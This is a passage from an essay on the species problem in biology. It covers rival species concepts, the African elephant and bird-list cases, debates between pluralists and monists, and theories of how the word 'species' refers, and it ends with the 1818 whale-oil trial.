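The biologist and philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised a similar objection, that the proposal does not distinguish species from lineages that have not yet diverged enough to count as species. De Queiroz replies in *Different species problems and their resolution* (2005) that every separate lineage is already a species, so there are no such lineages. He grants that separation can be partial and can depend on the time scale. Populations that are separate over years, for example, may be connected over centuries. But he regards the remaining hard cases as problems of evidence or differences of scale, not problems with the concept.

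This reply is only partly convincing. A biologist who studies the lizards over ten years will call them separate, while one who studies them over ten thousand years, in which many more lizards drift across, may not. Neither has misread the evidence, and choosing between the two timescales is much like choosing a threshold for isolation. But the objection overstates the problem for animals that mate, because a biologist can measure gene exchange between two populations without first deciding whether fixed characters or niches matter. The unified concept therefore replaces several disputes with one about how much separation is enough.

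Asexual organisms are harder to fit under de Queiroz's definition, as they were under Mayr's. Something other than interbreeding must unite dandelions' lines of descent into a population, or each line would count as a species. If a shared niche unites them, the definition again includes an ecological requirement. De Queiroz says that it is controversial whether asexual organisms form population lineages at all, and that his argument does not depend on the answer. He also allows that different processes may hold lineages together in different groups, in which case "separately evolving" may mean something different for dandelions than for lizards.

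The philosopher Matthew Barker, in *We Are Nearly Ready to Begin the Species Problem* (2022), accepts that species are separately evolving lineages but wants a theory that also says what distinguishes them from subspecies and genera. He complains that de Queiroz and others leave the cohesion of a species vague. Barker suggests measuring how strongly gene flow, shared selection and similar traits reinforce one another over time within groups of populations. If species are special, they should cluster together on these measures, apart from larger groups such as genera. These measures would at least give "separate" a definite meaning. Barker says that nobody has yet tested the idea except by reinterpreting old data.

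Under the unified concept, "same species?" would also not always have a single, lasting answer. De Queiroz accepts that there would be many more species than biologists now recognise, and that two species could fuse into one if the barrier between them disappeared. The island lizards could become a species and then stop being one without changing themselves. He also accepts that one species can be nested inside another. Two animals could then belong to the same larger species but to different smaller ones, so the answer would be both yes and no.

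### The two African elephants

African elephants come in two kinds. Nuwer (2021) describes the savanna elephant as larger, with curving tusks, and living on open plains. The forest elephant is smaller and darker, with straighter tusks, and lives in the equatorial forests of Central and West Africa. *Mammal Species of the World*, a standard reference, listed them as two species in 2005. The IUCN's Red List listed them as one until 2021, so for sixteen years the answer to "same species?" depended on which reference a person consulted.

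African forest and savanna elephants interbreed where forest meets savanna, but geneticists have found hybrids at only 14 of more than 100 sites they examined there. At 9 of those 14, the hybrids lived alongside only one of the two parent kinds. According to *African elephant recognised as two separate species (2021)*, a news report, genetic studies date the split to 5 or 6 million years ago, about when the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. In 2018, Eleftheria Palkopoulou and colleagues compared whole elephant genomes and estimated that the two kinds had been almost completely isolated for about the last 500,000 years. Both figures can be right because lineages can exchange genes long after they begin to separate.

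| Concept | Relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, requiring substantial isolation | Hybrids at few of the sites where the two could meet | Two species |
| Biological, requiring complete isolation | Some hybrids exist | One species |
| Diagnosable | Differences in size, tusks and DNA, blurred only in hybrids | Two species |
| Exclusive ancestry | Most nuclear DNA separates the two, but some savanna elephants carry forest-type mitochondrial DNA | Two species, if it allows exceptions |
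| Ecological | Open plains for one, equatorial forest for the other | Two species |
| Unified (de Queiroz) | Almost complete isolation for about 500,000 years | Two species |

Forest elephant mitochondrial DNA probably reached savanna herds through hybrid females whose descendants kept mating with savanna bulls. Mitochondria pass only from mother to offspring, so this DNA remained after most other forest elephant DNA had disappeared. The same thing seems to have happened between polar bears and brown bears.

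The elephants count as one species only if separate species must be completely isolated. Wu (2023), in *What are species and how are they formed?*, argues that biologists can apply isolation consistently only if it means no exchange of genes at all. Otherwise they have to decide, for example, whether two groups are isolated when only their male hybrids are sterile. He admits that many generally recognised species would fail this test. Feder and Nosil (2023), in *Beyond dichotomies in species and speciation*, conclude more modestly that, unless isolation is complete, the point at which two groups become distinct species may be subjective. The exact point matters little for the elephants, because nearly any threshold short of complete isolation makes them two species.

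The IUCN's African elephant specialists considered anatomy, genetics, breeding, ecology and behaviour in 2019 and commissioned a genetic study before recognising forest and savanna elephants as separate species. IUCN's *African elephant species now Endangered and Critically Endangered* (2021) gives new genetic evidence as the reason for assessing the two separately. Several kinds of evidence supported the split, so the specialists could accept it without first agreeing on a species concept.

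When the Red List treated African elephants as one species, it classed them as Vulnerable. In 2021 it listed the savanna elephant as Endangered and the forest elephant as Critically Endangered, the most serious category for animals that still live in the wild. Savanna elephant numbers had fallen by about 60 per cent in half a century, while forest elephant numbers had fallen by 86 per cent in 31 years. A single assessment had made this difference easy to miss.

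### Four lists of the world's birds

Most people check whether two birds are the same species by looking them up in a list. *One avian taxonomic list to rule them all* (Almdale 2025) gives the totals from the four main world checklists in March 2019. The list used by BirdLife International, a conservation organisation, had 11,126 species, and the International Ornithological Congress (IOC) list had 10,896. The Clements list, which the recording website eBird uses, had 10,585, and the Howard and Moore list had 10,175. The longest list had 951 more species than the shortest, or about 9 per cent. Changing the species concept makes a much larger difference, since Barrowclough and colleagues estimated about 18,000 bird species under a phylogenetic concept.

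Two lists with the same number of species can still disagree, because they may split different birds. The lists' compilers began comparing them case by case in 2017, with a pilot project on ducks, geese and swans. According to AviList, the organisation that grew out of the project, ornithologists from all four lists met in Vancouver in August 2018 and agreed unanimously to form a committee.

The committee published its first unified list on 11 June 2025. *AviList*, the paper describing it, reports 11,131 species and over 1,000 resolved species-level conflicts between the earlier lists. There was roughly one conflict for every eleven species, so most birds were probably never in dispute. The IOC and Clements lists no longer make their own taxonomic changes, and BirdLife is changing its list to match the unified one fully.

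This settles what birdwatchers and conservationists should call a bird, but it doesn't show that the earlier lists were wrong about the disputed birds. Committee members can agree on how to classify each bird for different reasons. The agreement was also incomplete at first. The 2025 list mostly took its English names from the IOC list, and AviList left the choice of official English names to a committee that would start work later.

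### Which concepts people use

Biologists tend to favour the properties they study. De Queiroz observes that researchers on hybrid zones emphasise barriers to breeding, ecologists emphasise niches, and museum taxonomists emphasise physical form. In 2005 he judged that the biological species concept was perhaps still the most widely adopted, though less popular than thirty years earlier. The number of alternatives was also growing, and a third of the 24 concepts in one 1997 list were less than ten years old. Butlin and Stankowski wrote in 2020 that every biology textbook and lecture course still features the biological concept, but its place in teaching is weak evidence of what biologists use in research.

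There is better evidence about Red List assessors. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* surveyed 122 specialist groups and other bodies involved in the assessments, and all but six replied. Only BirdLife (the authority for birds) and a few mammal groups reported basing their decisions on a particular species concept. BirdLife follows the biological concept. Two groups had deliberately adopted the diagnosable version of the phylogenetic concept, and several others used it by default because their taxonomic sources did. One group said that the adoption of this concept had caused confusion about which taxonomy it was using.

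None of the groups for other vertebrates named a concept, although some had concerns about which species to accept. The groups for plants and invertebrates mentioned no taxonomic disputes. Most species may be clear enough to list without a definition, and the specialists may also take their species from published lists, leaving the choice of concept to the taxonomists who wrote them. Two of the mammal groups said they follow the biological concept but also try to conserve genetic diversity among subspecies, so what they protect depends less on where they draw the line between species.

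## One species concept, several, or none

Monists and pluralists disagree about whether one definition of species is correct or several are. The Red List's specialists can list most species without choosing a definition, but that does not settle the dispute. Marc Ereshefsky, a pluralist, also doubts that the species category exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument for pluralism, and Reydon (2005), in *Species as units of generalization in biological science*, quotes its main steps from a paper of 1992. It has four premises:

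1. Evolution produces different kinds of lineage. Interbreeding binds some together, selection for a shared niche binds others, and a common and unique ancestry unites others.
2. These kinds cross-classify organisms, so two plants can belong to one interbreeding lineage but to two ecological ones.
3. Each kind helps biologists explain something about evolution.
4. No kind is more important than the others.

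Ereshefsky concludes that biologists have several "incompatible but equally legitimate taxonomies". If lineages of different kinds always contained the same organisms, the definitions would all pick out the same groups, as the old tests of Ray and Buffon were supposed to. If one kind mattered more than the rest, a monist could accept that all the kinds exist and reserve the word "species" for that one.

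### A plurality in the world or in the mind

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg proposed a different basis for pluralism in 1994. He argued that the living world is too complex for human minds, so people should accept several classifications, each simplified and inaccurate. On this view, more intelligent beings would need fewer classifications, and perhaps none.

Ereshefsky thinks that evolution itself has divided organisms in several ways. Someone who knew the whole history of the finches on the coast and the island would still find that the brown-capped mainland birds share a fixed character but are not a complete branch of the evolutionary tree. Likewise, taxonomists who agree about the DNA of giraffes can count different numbers of species. Rosenberg could reply that a mind able to follow every giraffe would have no use for species, but that is a claim about what people need, and the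 different groupings would still exist.

Pluralists also differ over whether the same organisms can have more than one correct classification. Reydon quotes the botanist Brent Mishler and the philosopher Robert Brandon, who wrote in 1987 that each situation has a single best classification, although the criteria vary between situations. On this view, "same species?" has one answer for two oaks and one for two dandelions, reached on different grounds. Ereshefsky allows two correct answers about the same two oaks, which conflicts with the presupposition that "same species" names one relation.

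### Which classifications count

The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended a broad pluralism in 1984. Following Mayr, he distinguished explaining how a trait arises in an individual from explaining how it evolved. One biologist may ask which genes and developmental steps build a panda's thumb, and another may ask why selection favoured thumbs among the panda's ancestors. Kitcher thinks biologists need different species concepts for these two kinds of question. Those who study development can group organisms by similar genes, chromosomes or growth, whatever their ancestry, while those who study evolution need lineages. According to Reydon, Kitcher distinguishes at least nine concepts.

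Hull's case for treating species as lineages counts against species concepts that ignore ancestry. Natural selection makes a rare trait common only if parents pass it on, so the generations of anything that evolves by selection must be connected by descent. A collection of similar organisms with separate origins cannot evolve this way. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a related objection to Kitcher in *Sets, species, and evolution* (1984), arguing that an active research programme presupposes the genealogical idea of species, but that biologists are not using the idea of species as natural kinds.

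Reydon replies that some biologists do use it. He cites the study of how body parts function, and a tradition in developmental biology that looks for general laws of form. He also accuses Sober of ruling out such concepts in advance. This seems unfair, because in the passage Reydon quotes, Sober says the idea could be developed and calls it, for now, "a mere hope". Reydon and Sober disagree about how much serious research depends on the idea. Hull's argument does not settle that, because it applies only to things that evolve.

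John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" (1993) admits still more classifications, including those of people who are not biologists. Cooks separate garlic from onions by flavour, and timber merchants sell wood from unrelated trees as cedar. Dupré thinks these groupings can be as real as a botanist's. One objection, made in the encyclopedia, is that the culinary use of "species" is no guide to its meaning in biology, just as "How was work today?" is no guide to the meaning of "work" in physics. This is a good reason to keep cooks out of a dispute among biologists, but it does not show that their groupings are any less real. In *Promiscuous Realism*, Wilson (1996) criticises Dupré's larger conclusions about natural kinds and points out that Dupré's main strategy relies on debates about species. Even if Dupré is right about species, chemical elements may be different.

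In *For Pluralism and Against Realism About Species* (1995), the philosopher Kyle Stanford treats species concepts as ways of dividing organisms into groups for study, which depend on what biologists want to explain at a particular time. On this view, the answer to "same species?" could change because biologists' interests changed, even if nobody had learned anything new about the organisms.

Ereshefsky's pluralism is the narrowest of these, since he accepts Hull's argument and admits only lineages.

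| Pluralist | Which groupings count | Why there are several |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg | Useful simplifications | Human minds are limited |
| Kitcher | Groupings that serve biological explanation, by similarity or descent | Biologists have several legitimate interests |
| Dupré (1993) | Kitcher's, and some that matter only outside biology | People classify for many purposes, and nature supports many classifications |
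| Kyle Stanford | Groupings that suit biologists' explanatory interests at a given time | Those interests vary and change |
| Ereshefsky | Lineages only | Several evolutionary processes divide the tree of life |

### "Anything goes"

Sober, Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin object that pluralists have no principled way to reject bad species concepts. Dupré and Ereshefsky reply that pluralists can judge species concepts as scientists judge theories, by asking whether their assumptions are testable, whether they are consistent, and whether they fit other well-supported theories. Biologists can test, for example, the biological species concept's assumptions that interbreeding produces stable lineages and that organisms that cannot interbreed do not form them.

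This answers the charge that anything goes. Classifying birds by the first letter of their English names assumes nothing about nature that a biologist could test. But a testable assumption can be false. If some asexual organisms turn out to form stable lineages, a pluralist must either drop the biological concept or limit it to organisms that mate, as Coyne already does. The criteria also do not settle the pluralists' dispute over groupings by similarity. Ereshefsky excludes these groupings because he holds that species must be lineages, and Reydon objects that Ereshefsky assumes this without argument.

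Ghiselin has warned that pluralism would leave biologists unable to understand one another. Dupré (1999) discusses this worry while defending the view that no classification is uniquely correct. He nevertheless concedes something to the monists, according to Robert Wilson's introduction to the collection in which the essay appeared. Because biologists classify partly to communicate, Dupré now recommends one general hierarchy with species as its lowest unit.

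A single list, such as the unified bird list of 2025, can serve that purpose without agreement on one theory of species. Specialists can also say which concept they are using, and Ereshefsky has suggested the terms "biospecies", "ecospecies" and "phylospecies". Ghiselin's worry has some basis, since a Red List group reported confusion after some taxonomists adopted a phylogenetic concept, but labels like these would probably have prevented most of that confusion.

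### The same fish in different lakes

The sticklebacks of British Columbia are a good test of the claim that different kinds of lineage cross-classify organisms. Several isolated lakes each contain a bottom-feeding form and an open-water form. Each form is closely similar in shape and behaviour from lake to lake. In the laboratory, bottom-feeders from different lakes interbreed freely, but they interbreed with open-water fish only to a limited extent.

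The bottom-feeders of all the lakes therefore form one group when classified by breeding and way of life, but not when classified by descent. Genetic studies that Reydon cites found no ancestor that all the bottom-feeders share with each other but not with any open-water fish, so a branch of the evolutionary tree that contained every bottom-feeder would contain open-water fish too. Similar conditions most likely produced the same two forms more than once. Howard Rundle and Dolph Schluter, who study the fish, describe the repeated evolution of the "same" species in different lakes, with "same" in quotation marks. They hesitate to give the two forms the formal status of species, because classification requires an unbroken segment of the tree.

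Matthew Barker argued in 2019 that pluralists have not shown that their kinds of lineage are distinct. According to the encyclopedia, he claims that many interbreeding species and ecological species do not differ in any way that matters to explanation or prediction. The diverging groups of the bacterium *Shewanella baltica* fit this claim, because gene exchange and ecological selection work together in them.

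The number of such cases matters less than Barker's objection suggests. Pluralism requires only that species concepts classify some lineages differently, as they do with the sticklebacks. Reydon adds that two groupings can contain exactly the same organisms and still be different sorts of thing if biologists use them to explain different things. But if the groupings usually contain the same organisms, pluralism has little effect on most questions of the form "same species?", and someone asking about two robins can safely ignore it.

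Barker also argues that pluralists overlook a similarity they rely on. They describe interbreeding, ecological and phylogenetic species all as basal lineages, the smallest lineages recognised in the traditional ranks. If all species are basal, he says, they have something biologically important in common after all.

"Basal" probably does not name a single property here, because which lineage is smallest depends on how lineages are divided. When the beetles on opposite banks of the river eat different trees but would still interbreed, the smallest ecological lineages are the northern beetles and the southern beetles, but the smallest interbreeding lineage contains both. "Basal" may therefore mean little more than "ranked as a species by this concept", and that meaning cannot explain why the different concepts belong together.

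### Cohesion as the common effect

Barker has a more substantial proposal about what species share. He thinks pluralists look for unity in the causes of species when they should look at the effect of those causes, which is cohesion. In his view, species are feedback systems in which one process that holds populations together strengthens another.

In his example, a South American plant, selection favours a flower colour that attracts pollinators. The pollinators visit more often and carry the plant's genes to other populations, so selection has increased gene flow. The hypothesis would be easiest to confirm in plants and animals that mate. Selection also acts on an asexual dandelion population, but no pollen carries genes between its lines, so the feedback, if there is any, must work differently. A defender would have to show either that such populations are cohesive enough to count as species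 or that they are not species. The second option would repeat the main difficulty with the biological concept.

The philosopher Richard Boyd had earlier proposed another way to fit several causes into one category. He treats a species as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because certain mechanisms maintain the cluster. Dogs usually have four legs and two eyes because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar selection, though no such trait is essential to being a dog. The mix of mechanisms can vary from one species to another. According to Wilson's introduction, Boyd regards his account as a form of pluralism, while Wilson, who holds a version of the same theory, thinks it is incompatible with pluralism.

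The encyclopedia raises two difficulties for Boyd. First, his theory is meant to explain why members of a species are alike, but species also contain lasting differences, such as those between males and females or between caterpillars and butterflies. Second, when populations differ in both their traits and the mechanisms acting on them, biologists treat them as one species because of their shared descent. Boyd counts descent as one mechanism among several and treats similarity as decisive. On his account, the bottom-feeding sticklebacks of different lakes could be a single species, which many taxonomists would reject.

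### Whether interbreeding matters most

Some monists accept that there are several kinds of lineage but deny that they are equally important. Coyne and Orr, like the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, hold that interbreeding lineages have mattered much more than others in the evolution of life, and that only these deserve to be called species. A familiar problem with this view is that most organisms, being asexual, would belong to no species.

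How serious that drawback is depends on what one expects a species to be. According to Wilson's introduction, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues in an essay that species with a complex internal organisation evolved at a certain point in the history of life, much as multicellular bodies did. Only some groups of organisms have reached that stage. If he is right, saying that a bacterium belongs to no species of this kind is no stranger than saying that it has no organs. But Sterelny doubts that one definition covers every species, and microbiologists would still need a word for the groups they study.

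Importance also depends on the question. Interbreeding explains why blackbirds and starlings stay distinct in one wood, but selective sweeps are more useful for explaining why a pond's bacteria are so alike. A monist would have to show that one of these questions matters more than the other, and judging by the number of organisms or the length of time involved would favour the question about bacteria.

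Comparisons of the concepts have not produced agreement either. Hull compared many species concepts in 1997 and reached what he called the "grudging conclusion" that none was best by his criteria. The biologist Richard Mayden made a similar comparison and became a monist. Hull later attributed the difference partly to their jobs, since a working biologist has to commit to a theory while a philosopher can survey the options. This explains why Mayden might want a single concept, but it is not evidence that he chose the right one.

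Practical aims also favor different concepts. The encyclopedia describes biologists who prefer the biological concept for conservation, arguing that phylogenetic concepts would spread limited money over too many species, many of them small populations unlikely to survive. The anthropologist Robert Attenborough prefers a phylogenetic concept for fighting malaria because it better distinguishes mosquito groups that look alike, only some of which may carry the parasite. Both arguments are reasonable guides to action, but neither shows what a species is. An official could, without contradiction, use the biological concept to allocate conservation money and a phylogenetic one to plan mosquito control, which is roughly what pluralists would expect.

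### From many kinds of species to no category

Ereshefsky argues that if there are several kinds of species, biologists should doubt the species category itself. He accepts that *Homo sapiens* and the domestic dog exist, but doubts that a single rank includes them both along with oaks and gut bacteria.

His argument requires looking for a feature that all species share and that genera and families lack. In his view, all species are lineages, but so are all genera. No single process holds every species together. Species also lack a common structure, because members of a sexual species exchange genes within each generation, while asexual organisms are connected only through a common ancestor. Members of a species often look alike, but so do members of some genera. Some biologists say that only species evolve as units, but Mishler and Donoghue found that many larger groups do too.

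The encyclopedia describes this list of candidates as incomplete and gives three possible responses. Sober thinks biologists should keep looking for the unifying feature. Kitcher and Dupré prefer to define a species as any one of several things, such as an interbreeding lineage, an ecological lineage, or a phylogenetic unit. Ereshefsky thinks biologists have looked long enough and should doubt that the species category is real.

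The definition with alternatives can give inconsistent answers to "same species?" If Van Valen is right about oaks, a bur oak in Quebec belongs to the same interbreeding lineage as a nearby swamp white oak and to the same ecological lineage as a bur oak in Texas. If sharing either kind of lineage is enough, the Quebec bur oak is the same species as both of the other trees. But the swamp white oak and the Texas bur oak share neither kind, so they are different species. The relation is therefore not transitive and cannot sort the three trees into separate groups. A pluralist can avoid the contradiction only by saying which kind of lineage is meant each time.

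Sober's advice is hard to refute, because a failed search doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. De Queiroz offers a candidate, the separately evolving lineage, but this raises the question of how separate a lineage must be. Ereshefsky's conclusion also depends on the idea that a real category must have one feature that unites its members and excludes everything else. Vitamins have no common chemical structure, yet nutritionists have good reason to study them together. But vitamins are grouped by their role in the diet, so someone who defends species in the same way has to say what role species share.

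### Keeping the word

In *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism* (2003), Ingo Brigandt accepts pluralism but argues that biologists should keep the general species concept, because it is useful and theoretically important, and people can make sense of it despite its several specific definitions. He treats species as an "investigative kind". Biologists notice that organisms fall into groups, presume that something explains this, and use the word "species" to direct their search for it. The search may find different explanations for different organisms without becoming pointless.

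Brigandt's argument seems strong enough to show that pluralism about species does not imply that the general concept should be eliminated. Dobzhansky needed a general word to ask why no unbroken series of intermediates connects cats and lions, and he could ask this before he knew the answer. But a word can guide research without picking out a single relation. Biologists can agree to investigate what keeps oaks distinct and still disagree about whether two particular oaks are the same species.

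Reydon takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks "species" is a homonym, one word for several unrelated concepts, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Biologists use it in three roles whose requirements conflict. A unit of classification should be stable and not overlap with others. A unit that takes part in evolution has to change. A unit covered by general laws must be a class, whose members could in principle turn up anywhere. He finds four concepts in use and gives them new names.

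| Reydon's name | What it stands for | A definition he places here |
|---|---|---|
| Evolveron | Living populations that act as a whole in evolution | Mayr's biological concept |
| Phylon | A segment of the tree of life, including its dead members | Most phylogenetic concepts |
| Organism-kind | A class of organisms alike in structure or behaviour | Concepts based on resemblance |
| Evolveron-kind | A class of separate populations with similar positions in evolution | Van Valen's ecological concept |

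Reydon's terms clearly describe the bottom-feeding sticklebacks of two lakes as different evolverons that belong to the same evolveron-kind. Placing Van Valen in the last row is more questionable, since he defined species as lineages. Reydon acknowledges the problem and points out that Van Valen allowed a species to have more than one origin.

Calling "species" a homonym is probably too strong. Reydon compares the difference between an evolveron and a phylon to the difference between an animal's body today, which consists of living cells that take part in its metabolism, and its body over its whole life, which includes cells that died years ago. The comparison is apt, but nobody concludes from it that "animal" has two unrelated meanings. The living population and its history are closely connected, and a biologist who studies one usually learns something about the other. The case for separate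 words is stronger for classes of similar organisms with no shared history.

Reydon's criticism of Ereshefsky is more persuasive. If biospecies, ecospecies and phylospecies are all basal lineages produced by different forces, Ereshefsky has dropped the word "species" but kept the concept. Barker makes much the same observation and takes it as support for monism. Ereshefsky seems not to mind, as he wrote in 1992 that if readers regard his position as "just a complicated form of monism", his arguments have succeeded.

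Aaron Novick (spelled "Novak" in the encyclopedia) and the microbiologist Ford Doolittle take a middle position in a 2021 paper. They agree that different processes produce the groups called species, but think the general concept is worth keeping because it organises the study of those processes. They describe species concepts as patchworks. For example, biologists developed the biological concept for animals and plants and later adapted it to bacteria that recombine, so it now has one version for each, linked by that history. Novick and Doolittle also think that gene exchange and selection both contribute to most clusters of microbes, to varying degrees, so a microbiologist needs both the biological and the ecological concept to explain a single cluster.

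The *Shewanella* groups are a good illustration, and the patchwork account explains better than homonymy why biologists who use different definitions can still learn from one another. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether two bacterial cultures are the same species, because it includes both answers when recombination and selection give different boundaries, as they seem to in *Thermotoga*.

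### Classification without ranks

In 1982 Mishler wanted the criteria for species to vary between groups of organisms, but he later concluded that biologists should abandon the species rank. In his essay in the 1999 collection, he argues that taxonomists should recognise groups at every level in the same way, by evidence that each consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. He thinks the many definitions of species have failed to single out one level of the tree of life because no level is special. Ereshefsky also wants to replace the traditional ranks, although he warns against making the change lightly.

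Mishler's system would still have smallest groups, since taxonomists can name only so many branches. In 2018 he and John Wilkins called these groups SNaRCs, for "smallest named and registered clade" (a clade is a complete branch). As the name implies, a SNaRC is smallest because nobody has yet had reason to name a smaller clade within it.

On the finches' tree, an ornithologist using this system would no longer say whether a bird from population A and a red-capped bird from the island are the same species. She could say that they belong to a branch that excludes populations B and C, and that all four populations belong to a larger branch. She could also say that the bird from A is more closely related to the island bird than to a bird from C. These answers are definite and do not depend on where anyone draws the boundary of a species.

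Mishler's proposal removes a species boundary that many people want. Conservation laws protect listed species, and a lawyer who learns that two animals share some branches and not others still has to decide whether the law covers both. Monophyly also becomes hard to apply near the tips of the tree, where the proposal makes the greatest difference. Animals that mate inherit genes from two parents, and those genes have different histories, so an interbreeding population may have no smallest branch to name. Reydon cites Diedel Kornet and James McAllister, who conclude that monophyly does not apply at the species level at all. Asexual organisms that seldom exchange genes form a tree much closer to what Mishler needs, so his system would be most practical for the organisms that the biological species concept leaves out.

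## What the word "species" referred to before the split

Mishler, like most people in this dispute, is proposing how biologists should classify from now on. His proposal leaves open what Buffon's readers meant when they asked whether the horse and the ass were the same species, or what a zoo visitor who has never heard of rival species concepts means by the same question today. The older word may have had a definite reference that its users could not describe, in which case their question already had an answer for biologists to discover. But if past use left the reference partly open, a translator who gives a plain yes or no adds something the question did not settle. Philosophers of language have studied this problem mainly through other words, such as "water", "mass" and "fish", and they disagree.

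### Deferring to experts

In the 1970s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to something definite even if most people who use the word cannot identify that thing. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he relied on other people who could tell the difference.

Putnam and Saul Kripke also explained how such a word first gets its reference. On their account, the causal theory of reference, someone applies a name to a sample, meaning that stuff and everything else with the same underlying nature, which scientists later discover. "Water" therefore referred to H2O long before chemistry existed, and people who called whales fish were making a mistake that biologists later corrected. If "species" works in the same way, the older question always had a definite answer, and a translator only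 has to pass on what biologists have discovered.

The theory fits the way biologists name species taxa. LaPorte (2004) explains in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* that a biologist who names a new species chooses a type specimen, usually keeps it in a public collection, and gives the name to whatever species the specimen belongs to. Henry Fairfield Osborn, for example, named *Tyrannosaurus rex* from a fossil in 1905. A type specimen may be a fragment of a skeleton or an unusual individual, so a biologist can name a species without being able to describe it.

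The fossil Osborn used to name *T. rex* was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, and philosophers have asked why the name does not apply to all dinosaurs. LaPorte answers that Osborn specified that he was naming a species, and *T. rex* is the only one of these kinds that is a species. This works if the specimen belongs to just one species. But a reticulated giraffe belongs to a smaller species under the four-species classification than under the three-species one, so a name given to "the species of this animal" could refer to either group unless "species" is defined more precisely.

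Suppose the word "species" also got its reference from samples, such as lions, horses and oaks, and means whatever kind of group these are. Biologists have examined the samples and found several kinds of group, including interbreeding lineages, ecological lineages and branches of the tree of descent. In 2021, someone who asked the experts whether Masai and southern giraffes were the same species could get a yes from the IUCN and a no from the researchers who had counted three species. Putnam's account does not specify whom to rely on when experts disagree for reasons other than ignorance. In *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, Brigandt (2005) makes a related complaint using the biological term "homology", which covers corresponding parts such as a human arm and a bat's wing. He argues that the causal theory, even with descriptions added, gives an incomplete account of how such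 terms refer.

A monist could reply that people defer to the experts who will eventually find the correct definition. The older question would then have a definite answer, but nobody could give it yet. All the experts already agree on most pairs, and deference works well for those.

Some cases may have no answer for experts to find. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, and concluded that it would not be water. De Florio and Frigerio, in *A Conceptualist View in the Metaphysics of Species*, imagine animals that evolve on another planet and are genetically and physically indistinguishable from lions. People bring some of them to Earth, where they breed freely with our lions. On a phylogenetic concept these are two species, because they have separate origins, although no test on a cub could show which species it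 belonged to. On the biological concept they seem to be one. Nobody who used the word "lion" in the past had to choose between ancestry and breeding, so it is hard to see how their usage could settle this case.

### Decisions that past use left open

LaPorte accepts a version of the causal theory, but he thinks scientists usually discover that a kind's name could apply to any of several kinds and then refine its meaning, rather than discovering what it meant all along. The philosopher Neil Levy, reviewing the book, gives LaPorte's example of the monotremes, the egg-laying animals that include the platypus. When naturalists first encountered them, the earlier use of "mammal" did not settle whether an egg-laying animal could be one. Naturalists decided that it could, but on LaPorte's view they could just as correctly have decided that it couldn't. They could even have concluded that "mammal"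 does not name a natural kind, as biologists did with "algae".

Birds are a more recent example. They descend from dinosaurs, so biologists who recognise only complete branches of the evolutionary tree as groups must either count birds as dinosaurs or stop treating dinosaurs as a proper group. If these biologists come to define "bird" by descent, LaPorte would call that a change in the word's meaning.

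These decisions are not arbitrary. Levy points out that biologists could have counted whales as fish or not, but could not correctly have counted them as rodents. According to Levy, LaPorte regards such refinements as progress because scientists replace statements that were neither clearly true nor clearly false with clearly true ones, and also learn something about the older usage.

According to a review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, biologists who accepted Darwin's theory of evolution dropped the condition that a species includes all the relatives of its members. They could have kept it and concluded that there is only one species, to which every organism belongs, and that no species has ever evolved into another. Nothing they had discovered about organisms ruled this out, but a word that covered every organism would have been useless for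 classifying them.

LaPorte concludes that before Darwin the word "species" "did not clearly and precisely refer to anything", because its users presupposed something false. Robert Wilson (2004), who quotes this in his review, thinks it bears on whether LaPorte's position is really moderate. The false presupposition does not seem enough to support LaPorte's conclusion. Chemists once presupposed that atoms could not be divided, and nobody infers that their word "atom" failed to refer. A better reason is that several candidate referents remained after biologists gave up the presupposition, and earlier usage favoured none of them.

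Darwin's remarks support this. He wrote in the *Origin* that "every naturalist knows vaguely what he means when he speaks of a species" (quoted in Bartlett 2015, *The Species Problem and Its Logic*). In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he called it "a hopeless endeavour" to decide whether humans are one species or several until naturalists generally accepted a definition of "species". He added that the definition must not include anything impossible to ascertain, such as an act of creation. This requirement would exclude the shared origin that had once connected the older tests.

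Wilson also asks why a change in a word's meaning should rule out a discovery about the kind. Biologists might refine the meaning of "bird" because they have discovered what birds are. LaPorte can answer that biologists discovered facts about ancestry but chose to define birds by it. That answer depends on biologists having had another reasonable choice. It is convincing for "species", which biologists have defined in several ways that they still defend, but would be less convincing for a word with only one good definition.

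LaPorte's evidence from outside biology is mixed. Chinese craftsmen worked nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered a similar mineral, jadeite. They recognised the difference immediately, but after some debate they applied their word for jade to both. Jewellers extended "topaz" from yellow stones to blue ones of the same structure, but refused to extend "ruby" to stones of other colours. Levy asks how much the difference between nephrite and jadeite mattered to the Chinese, since English speakers sometimes call koalas "bears" without thinking they are bears.

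Scientists' decisions about a word may not determine how everyone else uses it. The Notre Dame reviewer sees no benefit in persuading people that birds are dinosaurs or snakes are lizards, because people's reasons for distinguishing animals usually have little to do with evolutionary history. A New York jury had to consider a similar conflict forty years before the *Origin*.

### Whether whale oil was fish oil

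New York law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in the state, to protect the public from contaminated oil. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty of 25 dollars a barrel. Judd replied that whale oil was not fish oil, so the law did not apply. The Mayor's Court in New York City heard the case on 30 and 31 December 1818.

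Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. Judd's side called Samuel Mitchill, a former US senator and a professor of natural history and chemistry at Columbia. Mitchill testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", and that only politicians and lawyers still claimed otherwise. The jury found for Maurice after 15 minutes.

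Judd asked for a new trial. The judge, Recorder Richard Riker, knew that the legislature was considering a new bill and waited. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker thought this implied that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused Judd's request. Maurice then resigned because he thought the post was worth too little under the new law.

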